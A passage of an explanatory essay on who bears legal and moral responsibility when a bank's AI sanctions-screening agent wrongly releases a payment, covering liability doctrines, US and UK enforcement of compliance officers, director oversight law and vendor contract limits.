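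Lawyers often reply that the law can close the gap by making the firm liable. Employers already pay for accidents they couldn't have predicted, and strict liability under sanctions law makes the bank liable for the Volkonin payment whether or not it could have foreseen it. This settles who pays, but Matthias was also writing about moral responsibility, and a fine doesn't prove that anyone deserved blame. The philosopher John Danaher has called the remaining problem a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but can't find a suitable target. They may then blame whichever employee was closest to the failure.

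A better reply is that the gap is narrower than Matthias suggested. The bank couldn't have predicted that its agent would misjudge this invoice, but it could have predicted that the agent would misjudge some, and estimated how many by testing it. Whoever let the agent close alerts without review knew that it would sometimes be wrong. We blame a haulage company that sends out lorries with worn brakes even though it can't know which lorry will crash. If the bank tested the agent well and limited what it could do, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the rare mistake that got through, as with some accidents.

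### Gatekeepers and the judgments inside their software

Blame may also be the wrong place to start, because the bank isn't the main wrongdoer. In 1986 the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman analysed what he called gatekeeper liability, which falls on private parties who can stop someone else's misconduct by refusing to cooperate. A bank that screens payments is a gatekeeper. Because Volkonin lives abroad, the government can punish a bank that lets his money through more easily than it can punish him.

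Kraakman would use this only for serious misconduct that ordinary penalties fail to deter and that gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to stop. The gatekeepers must also be able to stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer tries somewhere else, and the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

AI affects the last two conditions in opposite ways. A cheap agent that reads every invoice lowers the cost of detection, which makes it reasonable to expect more from banks. But banks that use the same agent miss the same things, so together they may be less reliable as gatekeepers.

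Kenneth Bamberger's 2010 article *Technologies of Compliance* raised a different problem with automated gatekeepers. Laws often impose broad duties, such as managing risk reasonably, which programmers have to turn into instructions for a computer. Bamberger argued that in doing so they make legal judgments, which the code then hides from managers and regulators. The output also looks precise, so people trust it more than they should. For example, a bank that sets a matching threshold of 85% is deciding, through what looks like a technical setting, how many sanctioned people it is willing to miss.

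Language models have made part of this problem easier. The policy in Huyut's test was in ordinary English, so any lawyer could read it and object. It was harder to see how the models applied it. DeepSeek's model departed from the policy on dates of birth. A bank using that model would in effect have adopted a legal position that its lawyers had rejected, and would have found out only by studying the model's decisions. If the bank later pleaded that it didn't know, it would also be admitting that nobody had checked.

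### Strict liability or credit for a sound programme?

Strict liability avoids the question of what the bank knew. It also gives the bank a reason to reduce misses in ways no regulator has thought of, since the bank pays for every miss that comes to light. The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that strict liability affects how much of a risky activity people undertake as well as how carefully they do it. A bank that pays for its AI agent's misses, for example, has a reason not to give the agent the hardest alerts.

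But strict liability can discourage a bank from looking for its mistakes, as the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen showed in 1994. Suppose an agent lets through 10 forbidden payments a year, and the authorities fine the bank $50,000 for each one they discover. If they discover one, the bank pays $50,000. Suppose the bank then starts testing the agent, which cuts the misses to 4 but creates records that reveal all 4 to the authorities. The bank now pays $200,000, four times as much, even though it let through six fewer forbidden payments.

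In 1997 Arlen and Kraakman recommended combining strict liability with lower penalties for companies that monitor, report and cooperate. In the example, halving the fines for the bank that tests would still leave it paying $100,000, twice what it paid when it didn't test. The discount would have to exceed 75% before testing saved the bank money, even if the tests were free. The alternative is to raise the fine for banks that don't test. At $150,000 per payment, the bank would expect to pay $150,000 a year without testing, compared with $100,000 if it tested and paid half the original fines.

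Under a fault standard, a bank with reasonable controls would pay nothing, so it could look for its agent's mistakes without fear of liability. Britain applies a version of this standard to the criminal offence of failing to prevent fraud, which took effect in September 2025. A large organisation is liable for certain frauds that its staff or agents commit for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent them.

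It is hard for a court or regulator to decide what is reasonable, because the bank knows much more about its agent than they do. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec warned in 2003 that giving companies credit for compliance programmes can lead to "cosmetic compliance", which looks good on paper but prevents little. A bank that has met the standard also has less reason to improve.

AI makes a fault standard somewhat more practical. A regulator can ask an AI agent to decide the same 10,000 test cases before and after every policy change, which it couldn't ask of a human analyst. This produces a measured miss rate, which is harder to fake than a policy document, though a bank could still choose easy cases. For forbidden payments, the mixture Arlen and Kraakman recommended still seems the best of these options, because it gives the bank a reason to prevent misses that its tests didn't find. OFAC's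 method is similar, but judging by the arithmetic, its discounts may be too small for a bank that has little fear of discovery.

### What US prosecutors ask about AI

Federal prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when they decide whether to charge it and what penalty to seek. The Department of Justice's *Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations* create no presumption for or against charging a company, so a good programme can affect whether prosecutors bring charges.

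In September 2024 the Department of Justice's Criminal Division added questions about AI to its guidance for prosecutors, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). The guidance covers AI that a company uses in its business and AI that it uses "as part of its compliance program", such as an alert-clearing agent. Prosecutors are to ask whether the company has controls to ensure that the AI is trustworthy and reliable, how it enforces accountability for the AI's use, and "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?" Many banks might struggle with the last question if they have never measured how many true matches their analysts miss. The department was also thinking about criminals' use of AI. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* quotes the head of the Criminal Division, Nicole Argentieri, on "false approvals and documentation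 generated by AI". A forged invoice could deceive the bank's agent as easily as its analysts.

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced further guidance on AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence". The memorandum addresses the Volkonin problem fairly directly. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) reports that using AI doesn't change the elements of an offence, and that unexpected behaviour by a system doesn't create criminal liability on its own. Delegating a task to AI doesn't shield a company. Prosecutors look for responsible personnel who took part in the crime with the required mental state, which can include wilful blindness.

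This is much closer to the traditional doctrine than to Diamantis's proposal. If no one at the bank had any reason to expect the mistake, the agent's reading of the invoice would not make the bank criminally liable. The result would change if a manager suspected that sanctioned customers were getting through and made sure nobody saw the agent's notes. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court defined wilful blindness as believing a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. Failing to supervise the agent would not, alone, meet that definition.

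The memorandum guides prosecutors but doesn't bind judges, so a court could still accept a broader theory of what a company knows. According to the memorandum, deficient controls don't by themselves prove a company's state of mind "under most statutes", but Robinson notes that a footnote makes an exception for the Bank Secrecy Act. A bank can violate that Act simply by having an inadequate programme, so it can't assume that weak controls will matter only when prosecutors choose a penalty.

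A company can still get credit for a programme that failed. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the Justice Department's view that detecting misconduct in time to fix and report it "can strongly support" a finding that the programme worked. The department also rewards disclosure itself. The law firm Benesch says the department's revised enforcement policy explains more clearly when a company that reports itself will avoid prosecution, and that a company that narrowly misses the requirements will usually still get a non-prosecution agreement. These rewards are meant to solve the problem Arlen identified.

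Prosecutors also examine what the company allowed the AI to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls suited the risk. Telling the agent to "follow the law" isn't enough by itself. Keeping no records isn't a safe way for a bank to avoid the issue either, because the department wants prosecutors to consider whether a company can give a reliable account of what its people and its AI did, and whether it was reasonable to choose an AI provider that stores no prompts or outputs. The agent's notes on the Volkonin invoice would show a prosecutor that it had the old address when it closed the alert. They would also be the bank's best evidence that the agent had made a mistake and that nobody had told it to let the payment through.

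## Can a compliance officer or director be held personally responsible?

The Justice Department's memorandum directs prosecutors to people who took part in a crime, but an officer can lose money or a career over a failed AI agent without committing a crime. Suppose the bank's chief compliance officer approved the agent that released Volkonin's payment. She had seen good results from a six-week trial, and the vendor had told her in writing that it was confident the agent was ready. Whether she is personally liable depends on where the bank operates and on what she did before and after approving it.

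### Reasonable steps in Britain

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in March 2016, a bank has to set out in writing what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can act against that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it, but they must prove the failure. Parliament had first passed a version that made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but replaced it in May 2016.

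Several managers may share responsibility for one AI agent. DLA Piper's *FCA and PRA AI Update* explains that the managers in charge of operations and risk are responsible for AI systems, and a bank usually also has named managers for compliance and money-laundering reporting. Addleshaw Goddard thinks a senior manager is unlikely to escape responsibility by pointing to the people in charge of IT and risk.

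The closest case to our compliance officer's is that of Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. In April 2018 TSB moved its accounts from the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. SABIS, the IT arm of TSB's new Spanish owner, had built the platform and would run it. The data transferred safely, but online, telephone and branch services failed, and TSB took until December to fix all the problems.

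About two weeks before the move, SABIS wrote to TSB that it was confident the platform would be ready, and mentioned similar assurances from its own suppliers. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety and soundness of British banks, found that these were partly "statements of good intention or expectation" about unfinished work. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) to Abarca, he didn't check whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically, and he didn't ask for an updated letter before the move. He told the board in a single paragraph that SABIS was prepared and that he was satisfied with its confirmation. The board's papers didn't include the letter. Services that moved to the platform earlier had already had problems, but Abarca didn't have TSB formally reassess SABIS.

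Abarca had run SABIS's Spanish company before he joined TSB, so he probably knew this supplier better than most customers know theirs. The PRA still expected him to check what SABIS told him. It set his fine at 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, then reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled. The PRA made no finding that he had been reckless or dishonest, so a senior manager can be fined for poor judgement alone. It had already fined TSB £18.9 million.

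The vendor's letter puts the compliance officer in much the same position as Abarca. The vendor corresponds to SABIS, and the developer of the agent's model corresponds to one of SABIS's suppliers. She should have asked for the test results behind the vendor's confidence, found out whether the vendor had tested the version of the model that the bank would use, and followed up anything that went wrong in the trial. A well-drafted contract wouldn't have been enough, since the PRA told Abarca that he couldn't simply rely on the suppliers having contracts that met its outsourcing rules.

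However, TSB's customers noticed the failure almost at once, and the steps Abarca had missed were fairly obvious. An agent can pass every sensible test and still misjudge an old address on an invoice. The notice gives little idea of how much testing would be enough for such an agent.

Addleshaw Goddard discusses a harder case, in which a manager approves an AI tool that did well in a pilot. The manager has been told that the tool might sometimes behave unexpectedly and has put imperfect safeguards in place. Customers get decisions in two days instead of a month. The outcome is the same as before in 95% of cases, but the tool fails badly in the other 5%. Addleshaw Goddard sees strong arguments that the manager is not "personally culpable", but considers the matter arguable under the current rules.

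The argument is weaker for sanctions screening. In the example, faster decisions helped most customers, which partly made up for the failures, but releasing innocent payments sooner doesn't make up for sending money to people on the sanctions list. The compliance officer would do better to show that the agent missed fewer true matches than the analysts it replaced. She could only show this if she had measured the analysts' misses before approving the agent.

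Managers have asked for clearer guidance. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called on the FCA to explain by the end of the year how much assurance it expects from senior managers who use AI. In October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought the examples did little to clarify what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026). In November the FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports.

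The more the bank delegates to AI, the harder it may also be for a manager to defend herself. The FCA's Mills Review predicts that the regime will work well when AI assists people or makes recommendations. It predicts more difficulty when AI prepares decisions for people to authorise, and a "pressure point" when people only monitor, because managers may find it hard to show that they had meaningful control. The compliance officer would still be accountable for an agent that closes alerts on its own, but she would have less evidence that she had taken care.

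### Penalties for US compliance officers

The United States has no equivalent regime for all senior bank managers, but the Bank Secrecy Act allows penalties against individuals. The best-known case concerns Thomas Haider, former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram. The case appears to be FinCEN's first attempt to penalise an individual for mismanaging an anti-money-laundering programme, according to Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017).

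FinCEN assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider in December 2014, and federal prosecutors sued to collect it (Steptoe, *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office*). His lawyers argued that the Act did not make individuals responsible for a company's failures. Judge David Doty disagreed, citing language in the Act that allows penalties against a company's directors, officers and employees (Thomson Reuters, *MoneyGram CCO temporary employment bar*). In May 2017 Haider settled, agreeing to pay $250,000 and accept a three-year ban from compliance work at any money transmitter (FinCEN, 2017). Because he settled, no appeals court reviewed Doty's reading of the Act.

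Haider acknowledged that he had let MoneyGram outlets stay open despite evidence of consumer fraud and had failed to adopt a policy for closing high-risk ones. He had also set up the programme in a way that kept fraud reports from the analysts responsible for reporting suspicious activity, according to Mondaq's *CCO of Money Transfer Company Settles Case Involving AML Compliance Failures*. A compliance officer could repeat this last failing with an AI agent by giving it payment records but not customers' fraud complaints. The agent might then close alerts that the complaints would have shown to be serious.

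FinCEN's 2020 case against Michael LaFontaine, a former chief operational risk officer at U.S. Bank, more closely resembles the failure of an automated control. The bank had capped the number of alerts its monitoring software produced, largely because it had too few people to review them. FinCEN fined LaFontaine $450,000 after finding that regulators and his own subordinates had warned him about the caps.

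Both men had warnings, but the officer who approved the agent had none, so these cases provide little support for penalising her over the first missed payment. Her position would be much worse if her analysts had told her that the agent was closing true matches and she had left it running to keep the queue short.

### Signing for the programme in New York

New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) requires directors or senior officers to vouch for their institution's controls every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. Its rule, Part 504, covers state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, and businesses such as money transmitters. *Annual Board Resolution or Senior Officer(s) Compliance Finding*, in the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, requires each institution to submit either a board resolution or a finding by one or more senior officers by April 15, and to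 keep the supporting records for five years. If the board adopts a resolution, every director must sign it, according to WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016).

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Regulation Addressing Anti-Money Laundering Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Requirements* (2016), the signatories certify that they have reviewed the necessary documents, which can include reports from outside vendors, and have taken "all steps necessary" to confirm that the programme complies. They also certify that it complies to the best of their knowledge. Part 504 requires testing before and after a system goes live, including tests of its input data and output. If the bank last tested its agent in November and the provider changed the model in February, an officer who knows about the change and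 signs in April without a new test would have trouble claiming that she took every necessary step.

In its first draft, the department threatened officers with criminal penalties for an incorrect certification. It dropped that wording from the final rule, but the Westlaw Journal still warned that signatories could face a regulatory penalty or criminal liability if the controls proved deficient.

In 2022 DFS fined Robinhood Crypto, a cryptocurrency trading company, $30 million for several violations, including improper certification. DFS found the company's compliance programme so deficient that its 2019 certifications "should not have been made and, thus, violated the law", according to Compliance Chief 360's *NYDFS Fines Robinhood Crypto $30M for BSA/AML Compliance Failures*. The company had too few compliance staff in 2019 and 2020, when alerts across the wider Robinhood group rose by more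 than 500%, according to Steptoe's *DFS's First Enforcement Action Against a Blockchain Company*. Because the penalty fell on the company and covered other violations too, the case is weak evidence that DFS would pursue an officer who signed in good faith. But signing makes it harder for her to claim later that someone else was responsible for the agent.

### Red flags in Delaware

Shareholders can also try to make directors and officers repay the company for losses caused by a failure. Many large US companies, including the parents of several of the biggest banks, are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed most of the law on this. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to ensure the company has a system for reporting legal problems to them.

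It is very hard for shareholders to hold directors personally liable for a compliance failure. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they completely fail to set up a reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. Either way, the shareholders have to show bad faith. AmSouth's directors had set up a reasonable system, so they won even though employees had failed to use it properly.

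Directors whose AI agent misses suspicious payments could make the same defence. It would fail if they had never arranged to receive reports on how well the agent was working. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a suit proceed against the directors of an ice cream maker whose customers had died of listeria, because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Preventing money laundering is about as central to a bank as food safety is to an ice cream maker.

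In January 2023, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery confirmed that officers owe a duty of oversight, as directors do. The defendant, David Fairhurst, who was the company's global head of human resources, had argued that only directors owed this duty. The court later dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that they could bypass the board's right to decide whether to sue. An officer's duty usually covers only the officer's own area, though the officer may have to report a serious enough warning upward even if it concerns another department. A chief compliance officer would have a broad area to watch and would probably see warnings long before the board did.

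Lawyers call such warnings red flags. Directors normally learn of trouble through the company's controls, so they may not see a red flag when the control that should have raised it is the one that broke. Suppose the agent reviews 10,000 alerts a month and escalates 300 of them. After the provider changes the model, it escalates only 120. The board's monthly report now shows that the agent cleared 98.8% of alerts, up from 97%, and that the bank spent less on investigations, which the directors would probably take as good news.

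A court would be unlikely to find bad faith in directors who saw only that report. The numbers could come from a better agent or a broken one, and under *Stone*, directors aren't liable for failing to guess. It would be different if the compliance officer had told them that the agent was now clearing made-up payments to sanctioned people, and they had decided to wait until the end of the financial year to fix it. Red flags could also come from outside the agent, such as another bank blocking a payment that the agent had released, or police asking about a customer whose alerts the agent had repeatedly closed.

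This gives directors some protection if nobody tests the agent, because fewer red flags reach them. They must still try to set up a reporting system, but that rule limits the protection only in extreme cases, because a board that receives regular reports has a system even if the agent produced every figure in them. Delaware law is therefore better at punishing directors who ignored bad news than at making them look for it, though regulators can demand more of directors.

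### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a 2019 article, Elish argued that blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation at that person's expense.

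One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control room light showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, when it was actually stuck open. The operators received much of the blame, although the control room had misled them. A compliance dashboard that counts closed alerts can mislead in the same way, because it shows only that the agent closed them, not whether it should have.

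In a more recent case, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking away from the road. Uber had earlier cut the crew of its test cars from two operators to one. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Responsibility is harder to judge here because Vasquez failed at her job, but Uber had assigned one person to monitor a car that rarely required intervention.

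In a bank, the person most likely to end up in this position is the analyst who approves the agent's recommendations. An analyst who has to approve 600 closures in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. Before TikTok Pay had the agent, each case took 12 minutes, so an analyst could handle 40 a day. If the analyst approves the Volkonin closure, the bank's records will show that a person made the decision, even though nobody could properly read 600 files in a day.

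Elish's argument applies less well to executives, who usually have more control. The Senior Managers Regime is partly meant to keep blame from falling on junior staff. But an executive may lack the power that her title implies. Bethencourt writes in *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief* that Haider failed to overcome the sales division's resistance to disciplining and closing suspect MoneyGram outlets. Similarly, a compliance officer could be the one who signed the approval for an AI agent, even though the technology department chose it and the finance department cut the reviewers.

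### Does naming someone lead to better oversight?

The main argument for personal liability is that it gives someone a strong reason to demand proper oversight before anything goes wrong. Shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the bank, and managers may treat it as a business expense. The Mills Review suggests that personal accountability could discourage firms from pursuing "growth at all costs" in an AI race. An officer who could be fined herself has a reason to withhold approval of the agent until the bank pays for testing, and few chief executives would want to overrule her in writing.

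In 2014, Britain's financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, predicted that clearer individual responsibilities would improve behaviour. The PRA's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026) describes the regime as widely credited with making financial firms safer. But the PRA runs the regime, and the regime's effect is hard to separate from that of the other reforms after the financial crisis. The government seems to accept the principle of individual accountability, since HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* aims to make the regime more flexible while keeping strong accountability.

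Personal liability can also make officers too cautious. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee appears to have heard that unclear standards and fear of liability may be holding back the use of AI. An officer who adopts an agent might protect herself by requiring an analyst to approve every closure, without hiring enough analysts to do it properly. The rule meant to improve oversight would then have created a new moral crumple zone below her. Regulators can reduce this risk by asking how long each review took and how often reviewers disagreed with the agent, since people often accept automated recommendations they have no time to check.

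### When is it fair to blame the officer?

It is fair to blame a compliance officer for an AI agent's failure only if she had a real chance to prevent it. To have that chance, she needs direct access to the board and the authority to delay the agent's launch and switch it off without permission from the managers whose costs would rise, because the business could ignore an objection and carry on.

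She also needs to know what the agent misses, which she can't learn from the number of alerts cleared or a vendor's benchmark score. She needs results from test cases that resemble the bank's own customers, a comparison with its analysts, and prompt notice when the provider changes the model. Her staff must be able to bring her bad news. At Metro Bank, junior employees raised the data problem with senior staff long before the bank fixed it, so an executive there could have been uninformed and still at fault for not listening.

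How much time a compliance officer has to investigate test results depends on the launch date as well as her workload. When TSB's migration fell behind schedule, the bank departed from its testing plans to meet its deadline. If a chief executive has already announced that an AI agent will replace 200 analysts in June, a compliance officer who receives the test results in late May has little time to investigate them.

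An officer who lacks these things may still be to blame, because unlike the analyst with 600 files, she can usually refuse to sign or tell the board in writing what she needs. If she asks for monthly tests and the chief executive refuses to pay for them, most of the blame should move to the chief executive. If she signs knowing that nobody has tested the agent, she has accepted responsibility for a risk she could have refused.

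Her responsibility for the Volkonin payment depends largely on what she asked during the six-week trial. People under sanctions move house, so a changed address is an obvious case to test. If the trial included such cases and the agent handled them well, blaming her for one unusual invoice would be unfair. If she relied on the vendor's letter and never asked what the trial had covered, she made much the same mistake as Abarca.

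## Can the loss be passed to the vendor or the insurer?

A vendor's letter of confidence doesn't protect the officer who relied on it or shield the bank from its regulators, but the bank may still hope to get some of its money back. Suppose the vendor moved its agent to a new version of the underlying model without telling the bank, and the new version misread one kind of name. Before anyone noticed, the agent had released 120 forbidden payments of $40,000 each, including Volkonin's. OFAC's base penalty for a case that is neither egregious nor voluntarily disclosed would be $50,000 a payment, or $6 million in total.

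### The duty stays with the bank

In 2023, US bank supervisors stated in the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* that a bank's use of third parties "does not diminish its responsibility" to obey the law. A bank that rents an AI agent therefore owes the same duties as one that built its own. Without this rule, a bank could escape a duty by paying a company that has no banking licence for regulators to revoke.

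In September 2026 the supervisors proposed shorter guidance to replace the 2023 version. Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do, but examiners would give weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal also drops the lists of points for a bank to consider when negotiating a contract. Neither version is binding, but a small bank can show a vendor the 2023 lists and explain that its examiners may ask about each item. The older guidance still applies, since the supervisors extended the comment period to December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

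Regulators have also proposed closer supervision of core providers, the companies that run banks' main account systems, because some of them give banks little transparency (Campbell, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*, 2026). The FDIC wants an independent body to help certify whether vendors meet federal guidelines (Clark Hill, *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships*, 2026). Certification might expose a bad agent earlier, but it wouldn't oblige the vendor to cover the losses it caused.

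### What vendors promise

Most firms in the Bank of England's survey relied on vendor assurance and contracts, but published terms suggest that vendors often promise little in these contracts. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells sanctions data and screening tools, applies its *Core Terms* (2025) to all its products. These terms differ from the supervisors' 2023 list on almost every relevant point.

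| | What the supervisors suggest a bank consider | LexisNexis Risk Solutions' core terms |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on liability | A limit in proportion to the bank's possible loss | Twelve months' fees for the product concerned |
| Quality | Clear performance measures | The product comes "as is", with no warranty of accuracy |
| Indemnity | Repayment of losses from the vendor's negligence or violations of law | Repayment only of claims that the product infringes someone's intellectual property |
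| Audit | A right for the bank to audit the vendor | A right for the vendor to audit the customer |
| Changes | Notice of significant operational changes | No notice, unless the change materially reduces functionality |

The last row matters a lot in the example because a vendor that changes its model will usually believe the new version is better, so it would see no reduction in functionality to report. The bank would learn of the change from its own tests or from OFAC.

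The company's general US terms, the *LexisNexis Master Terms & Conditions*, are stricter in some ways. They limit the vendor's liability to six months' fees, and the customer has to cover the vendor's costs if a third party sues over the customer's use of the information. Customers need written consent to use the service to compare it with a competitor's data processing, so a bank would have to ask before running two products on the same alerts, which is a sensible way to look for misses. The vendor also isn't liable for failures caused by irregularities in how a government agency posts updated data files, which could easily include a day when the sanctions list won't download, unless the vendor's negligence contributed.

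Terms for generative AI protect the customer even less. LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *Generative AI Product Terms* (2025) exclude anything the AI generates from the warranties and indemnities in the main agreement, and require users to verify information before using it. They also prohibit customers from using the product to make decisions about individuals. A bank that used such a product to clear the Volkonin alert would breach its contract.

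Under the terms of Unit21, which sells AI agents for compliance work, customers acknowledge that the agent's output isn't meant to be the sole basis for compliance decisions "without appropriate human validation", and they assume all the risk of using it that way. They are also responsible for configuring any automated decision that the output triggers. The bank therefore has the weakest claim against the vendor when it lets the agent close alerts alone, which is also the arrangement that saves it the most money.

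The bank might recover nothing, even for losses within the limit. Technology contracts usually exclude "consequential" or "indirect" losses, meaning losses that a failure causes through an intermediate step. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that these exclusions tend to cover the losses a defective agent is likely to cause, including "regulatory fines triggered by an automated compliance failure". The bank could argue that a fine is a direct result of a failed sanctions control, but it would have to persuade a court.

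A large bank can negotiate better terms than the ones a vendor publishes. The supervisors suggest that banks with little bargaining power negotiate as a group. Lawyers also use a "super-cap", a higher liability limit for certain serious breaches. Pinsent Masons reports that customers increasingly get a super-cap or unlimited liability for breach of a supplier's promise not to train its general models on their data. A bank could ask for the same treatment if the vendor changes the model without notice. A vendor can keep a promise to give notice, though it cannot honestly promise that its agent will never misjudge a name.

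### From the vendor to the model's developer

The vendor often depends on another company's model. First AML, which sells software for customer checks, names OpenAI in its AI addendum as the subprocessor for its AI features and states that those features won't make decisions for users. Major AI providers typically limit damages to the previous twelve months' fees and disclaim the accuracy of their output, according to Reworked, a workplace technology publication.

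A company further up such a chain can refuse liability to the end customer and still keep a claim against that customer. The consulting firm Kroll offers clients a screening service that includes LexisNexis Risk Solutions' Bridger Insight XG. Under Kroll's *Terms and Conditions for Use of the LexisNexis Service*, LexisNexis takes no responsibility for decisions a client bases on LexisNexis information, but it can seek damages directly from the client if one of the client's users breaks the agreement and harms LexisNexis.

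Suppose the bank pays the vendor $400,000 a year. With a limit of twelve months' fees and no exclusions, the bank recovers at most $400,000 of the $6 million penalty and bears at least $5.6 million. With a limit of six months' fees, it bears at least $5.8 million.

Suppose ten banks use the same agent and each owes $6 million for the same fault. The vendor owes each bank $400,000, or $4 million in total. It pays the model's developer $500,000 a year to serve all its customers, so it can recover at most that amount. Of the $60 million in penalties, the banks bear $56 million, the vendor $3.5 million and the developer $500,000. The developer therefore pays less than 1% of the penalties, even if its new model caused the fault.

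A higher limit helps only if the vendor can pay. A start-up that owed ten banks $6 million each would probably go bankrupt, and each bank would then recover a fraction of its claim. This is why the supervisors' list also covers the vendor's finances and insurance.

### Suing outside the contract

British courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit on liability in a supplier's standard terms. In 1989 a faulty program from International Computers Limited (ICL) overcounted the people liable for a local tax in St Albans, so the council set the tax too low and lost more than £1 million. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000, but the courts held that the cap was unreasonable, partly because ICL had £50 million of insurance. A bank would find it harder to win, since judges usually expect large companies with their own lawyers to protect their own interests.

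Negligence law is even less promising. It mainly protects people from injury and property damage, and courts in both countries are reluctant to award damages for purely economic loss, where the claimant has lost only money. One reason, which the US Supreme Court gave in a 1986 case about defective ship turbines, is that businesses can divide such risks between themselves by contract. A fine is purely economic loss, and the core terms in the table expressly exclude that kind of loss.

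Careless advice is an exception. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords accepted that a company could be liable for a careless statement if it had taken responsibility for the statement and someone reasonably relied on it. An agent's note that a payee is not the man on the list looks much like such a statement. But the advertising agency that brought the case lost, because the bank it sued had given the mistaken credit reference "without responsibility". Vendors' disclaimers now protect them in the same way.

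Some claimants have tried to hold the vendor liable as its customer's agent. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which makes software for handling job applications, after more than 100 employers that used the software turned him down. US discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that employers had delegated the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, which would make Workday their agent. She ruled only that the claim was plausible, and no court has found that Workday discriminated.

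In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to bring age claims together, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). In November Workday asked her to break up the group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and argues that each customer switches on and configures the features (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*). The hearing on the age group is set for March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

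Even if Mobley wins, the bank in the example would gain little. His theory depends on the wording of discrimination laws, and it makes the vendor liable to the people it harmed, not to its customer. The closest equivalent in US sanctions law is a ban on causing someone else's violation. OFAC could perhaps use it against a vendor whose agent released the payments, but the vendor would pay the Treasury, and the bank would still owe its own penalty. Legislators have also shown no wish to relieve the firm that uses the AI of liability. Mills reports that since October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

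A bank can't claim under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. But only natural persons can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to property they don't use solely for work, or the loss of personal data files. The directive doesn't cover purely economic loss. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The European Commission had also proposed a law to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

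### Can someone else pay a fine?

Even if the contract doesn't block the claim and the bank proves that the vendor was careless, a court may refuse to make the vendor pay for the bank's fine, because a fine is meant to punish whoever broke the law. In *Safeway v Twigger* (2010), a British supermarket chain facing a penalty for price fixing tried to recover the money from the directors and employees involved. The Court of Appeal stopped the claim because competition law made the company itself responsible.

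In an older case with the opposite result, *Osman v J Ralph Moss* (1970), the court let a driver recover a fine from his insurance brokers. He had been convicted of having no insurance after his insurer collapsed. The brokers had placed him with that insurer and failed to tell him clearly that he was no longer covered. The court allowed the recovery because the offence didn't depend on fault and the driver had done nothing wrong.

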